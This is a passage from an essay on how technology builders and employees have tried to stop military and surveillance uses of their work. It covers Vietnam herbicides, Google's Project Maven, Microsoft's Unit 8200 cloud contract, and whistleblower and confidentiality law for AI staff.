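Better evidence also helped end crop destruction in Vietnam. In August 1970 Meselson and a doctor, John Constable, flew over a valley a few days after aircraft had sprayed its rice. The army officer with them said the fields were far too large for the local population and their terraces were a sign of enemy farming. Meselson and Constable compared their photographs with Air Force pictures from 1965 and found he was wrong on every point. In November they sent their findings to the American ambassador and to General Creighton Abrams, who commanded US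 forces in Vietnam. The ambassador and Abrams ordered a review that month, and on 9 December they recommended ending crop destruction. The last mission flew on 7 January 1971.

The sponsor was also losing interest. Abrams, the commander, had already told Meselson privately that he thought the herbicide programme was worthless, although the Joint Chiefs still supported it. The same photographs might have had much less effect if the weapon had been one he valued.

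According to Galston, DuBridge recommended an end to the spraying because of a private meeting at which Galston and Meselson explained the dioxin problem to military advisers. Meselson's account of the October meeting does not mention Galston, so they may have been describing different meetings. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases. Bridger considers this policy a rejection of the ecologists' arguments because of the exception, but the policy ruled out most of what Galston had campaigned against.

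### Google staff and Project Maven

Google's employees had a kind of influence that Galston lacked, because the company needed them. In March 2018 they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* reports that almost 4,000 people signed an internal letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

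On 1 June Google's executives told staff the company would not renew the contract. Google kept working on the 18-month contract until March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, took over the work, according to AI News (2019). Other technology giants had wanted the original contract, according to The Intercept (2019), so the protesters could have expected the Pentagon to find a replacement. Palantir's Maven system now scans drone and satellite images, flags possible targets and suggests weapons, according to an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

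Google's staff had much less success in 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that about 1,000 people had signed a protest letter by early May, roughly a quarter of the 2018 number. Google told staff it was proud to work with the military.

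Layoffs had made employees easier to replace, and several competitors had accepted similar terms. Google had also apparently learned from the 2018 Maven protest how to make the next one harder to organise. A former employee told Nolan that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many staff did not know about the new contract.

According to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, the new contract requires Google to remove safeguards that prevent lawful uses the government wants. The staff who wrote those safeguards could therefore be ordered to weaken them.

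### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The unit collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. It kept up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings in the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint of a later *Guardian* report, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Three sources from the unit told reporters that it had used the data to plan air strikes and justify arrests.

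In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) had described the Israeli defence ministry as an ordinary customer bound by its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. An internal review had already cleared the company, partly because, according to IHRB, the best-informed employees told the reviewers the least. Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200.

Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. Nobody on the review opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had made privacy commitments to its customers. The lawyers instead examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that this evidence supported parts of the press reports. He also thanked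 *The Guardian*, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It continued to supply the ministry with software, other cloud services and AI tools such as translation, and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

The cut-off came too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving the recordings, which had reportedly left the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered *The Guardian*'s questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions the reported plan to use a competitor but does not confirm it.

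The effects of the press and the staff are hard to separate. Employees had campaigned against the contracts for months, and protesters occupied Smith's office in late August. Microsoft dismissed several employees over the protests. IHRB credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, and the timing supports this, since Microsoft acted only after reporters had found what its first review missed. But the campaign had made the contracts a public issue before the article appeared. Shareholders had less effect. In December they rejected a proposal to assess how well Microsoft checks for human rights risks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

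Microsoft has since created a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously, and it is tightening its checks before signing national security contracts. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data, and that Microsoft's final report does not mention the staff who left its Israeli subsidiary, including the general manager.

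### Stopping one's own part and stopping the use

Google and Microsoft could control only what they supplied. The Pentagon kept Project Maven, and Unit 8200 apparently kept its recordings. Packard, by contrast, had authority over the people doing the spraying, so he could ban Agent Orange no matter who made it. At least seven companies made it, so if one had refused to sell, the military could have bought from the others.

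A builder who wants to stop a use therefore has to persuade the sponsor or someone with power over the sponsor, such as a minister, a court or a legislature. Otherwise, most of the possible suppliers would have to refuse to support that use. EFF, the digital rights group, has urged Google and Amazon, which also supply the Israeli defence ministry, to follow Microsoft's example. If they did, Unit 8200 would need another supplier or its own data centres, which would take time and money.

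Withdrawing can still be worthwhile, because the builder stops contributing to the harm and the sponsor may lose months finding a replacement. But a builder who announces a withdrawal should make its aim clear. Smith, for example, promised only to ensure that Microsoft's services were not used for mass surveillance of civilians, which the company could at least partly control.

### Would someone less careful take over?

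People who stay on a project they dislike often argue that someone with fewer scruples would replace them. The physicist Eugene Wigner similarly thought that others would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even if Edward Teller, its best-known advocate, had never been born.

Several of the cases fit the argument that someone else would have done the work anyway. Palantir took over from Google, and IHRB finds no sign that Palantir asked whether its targeting systems comply with the laws of war. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, competitors accepted them. Galston's thesis was probably dispensable too, because in late 1941, before Galston had finished his degree, the botanist Ezra Kraus had proposed using herbicides against Japanese rice crops and forests.

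But the argument assumes the careful person has some influence. Kistiakowsky worked on the Vietnam barrier for more than a year without reducing the bombing. The Google staff who stayed after 2018 could not prevent the 2026 contract. Legal experts told Nolan it looked like the most permissive contract of its kind so far.

Those who stay and object may also lose their positions. When some of Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, he dismantled the whole advisory system. According to Bridger, the administration often expected their successors just to approve its decisions. This supports the fear that replacements will be less independent, although these replacements did not come in because advisers had resigned.

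Staying on a project can also change the person. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, secretly hoped at first that the bomb would prove impossible. He later wrote that his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in the work. The project began in order to build a bomb before Nazi Germany did, yet when Germany surrendered, the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind".

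Builders deciding whether to stay could ask what misuse they have prevented in the past six months. An engineer who must approve every new target for an AI monitor may do more good by staying than one who only repairs the code. It would also help builders to write down in advance what would make them leave and give the note to a friend outside the project, since, like Weisskopf, they may not notice their own views changing.

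### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law written to protect people who report dangers at companies developing the most advanced AI models. The table compares it with two broader laws and a federal bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on the report |
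| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Public agencies, or people in the company who can act on the report |
| The federal law on defence contractors | Contractors' employees | A breach of law, abuse of authority or serious danger connected with a defence contract | Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, or managers who investigate misconduct |
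| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors who work on AI | A breach of federal law, or a serious danger to public safety, health or national security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and to send monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. An employee who proves retaliation can recover legal costs.

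The act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the misuse that builders of safety tools worry about. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company that used an AI monitor to find employees who talk to journalists would fall far below that threshold.

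An employee might have a better case if the company had secretly switched the monitor off. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their published safety plans. If the plan said the monitor watched the company's AI agents, reporting the deception could count as reporting a violation of the act.

California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported staff monitoring that they reasonably believed broke privacy or labour law. It gives little help when a use is harmful but legal, and a contract that permits all lawful uses allows such a use. The whistleblower law for defence contractors is broader because it also covers abuse of authority, but it has exceptions for intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

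Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would let employees seek reinstatement and double back pay, and would bar employers from making them sign those rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December 2026.

None of the measures in the table clearly protects someone who goes straight to the press. The reporting that prompted Microsoft to act relied partly on confidential sources, and an employee who did what those sources did could lose their job and have little legal recourse.

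### Secrecy rules and confidentiality agreements

Employers can also discourage reports through the contracts that staff sign. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news coverage, OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise.

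SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to block the reports it protects. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law gives employees a general right to publish what they know about a customer.

Government secrecy is stricter. Someone who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison, and American law doesn't accept the defence that the disclosure served the public interest. A security clearance may stop employees from telling their own managers what a military customer is doing. Microsoft is reviewing how it oversees clearances in some foreign countries, which suggests it sees a problem there. Before the work starts, a builder can reduce this risk by naming a senior person outside the project who has clearance and must hear complaints.

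Companies and agencies can also keep dangerous findings to themselves even when no formal rule requires secrecy. Dow discussed the dioxin problem with other manufacturers in 1965, but the public did not learn about the meeting for more than a decade. Bionetics finished its study in 1966, according to Bridger, but the Food and Drug Administration did not receive the results until late 1968, and the White House acted a year after that. Aircraft sprayed nearly 80% of the war's herbicide between 1966 and 1969.
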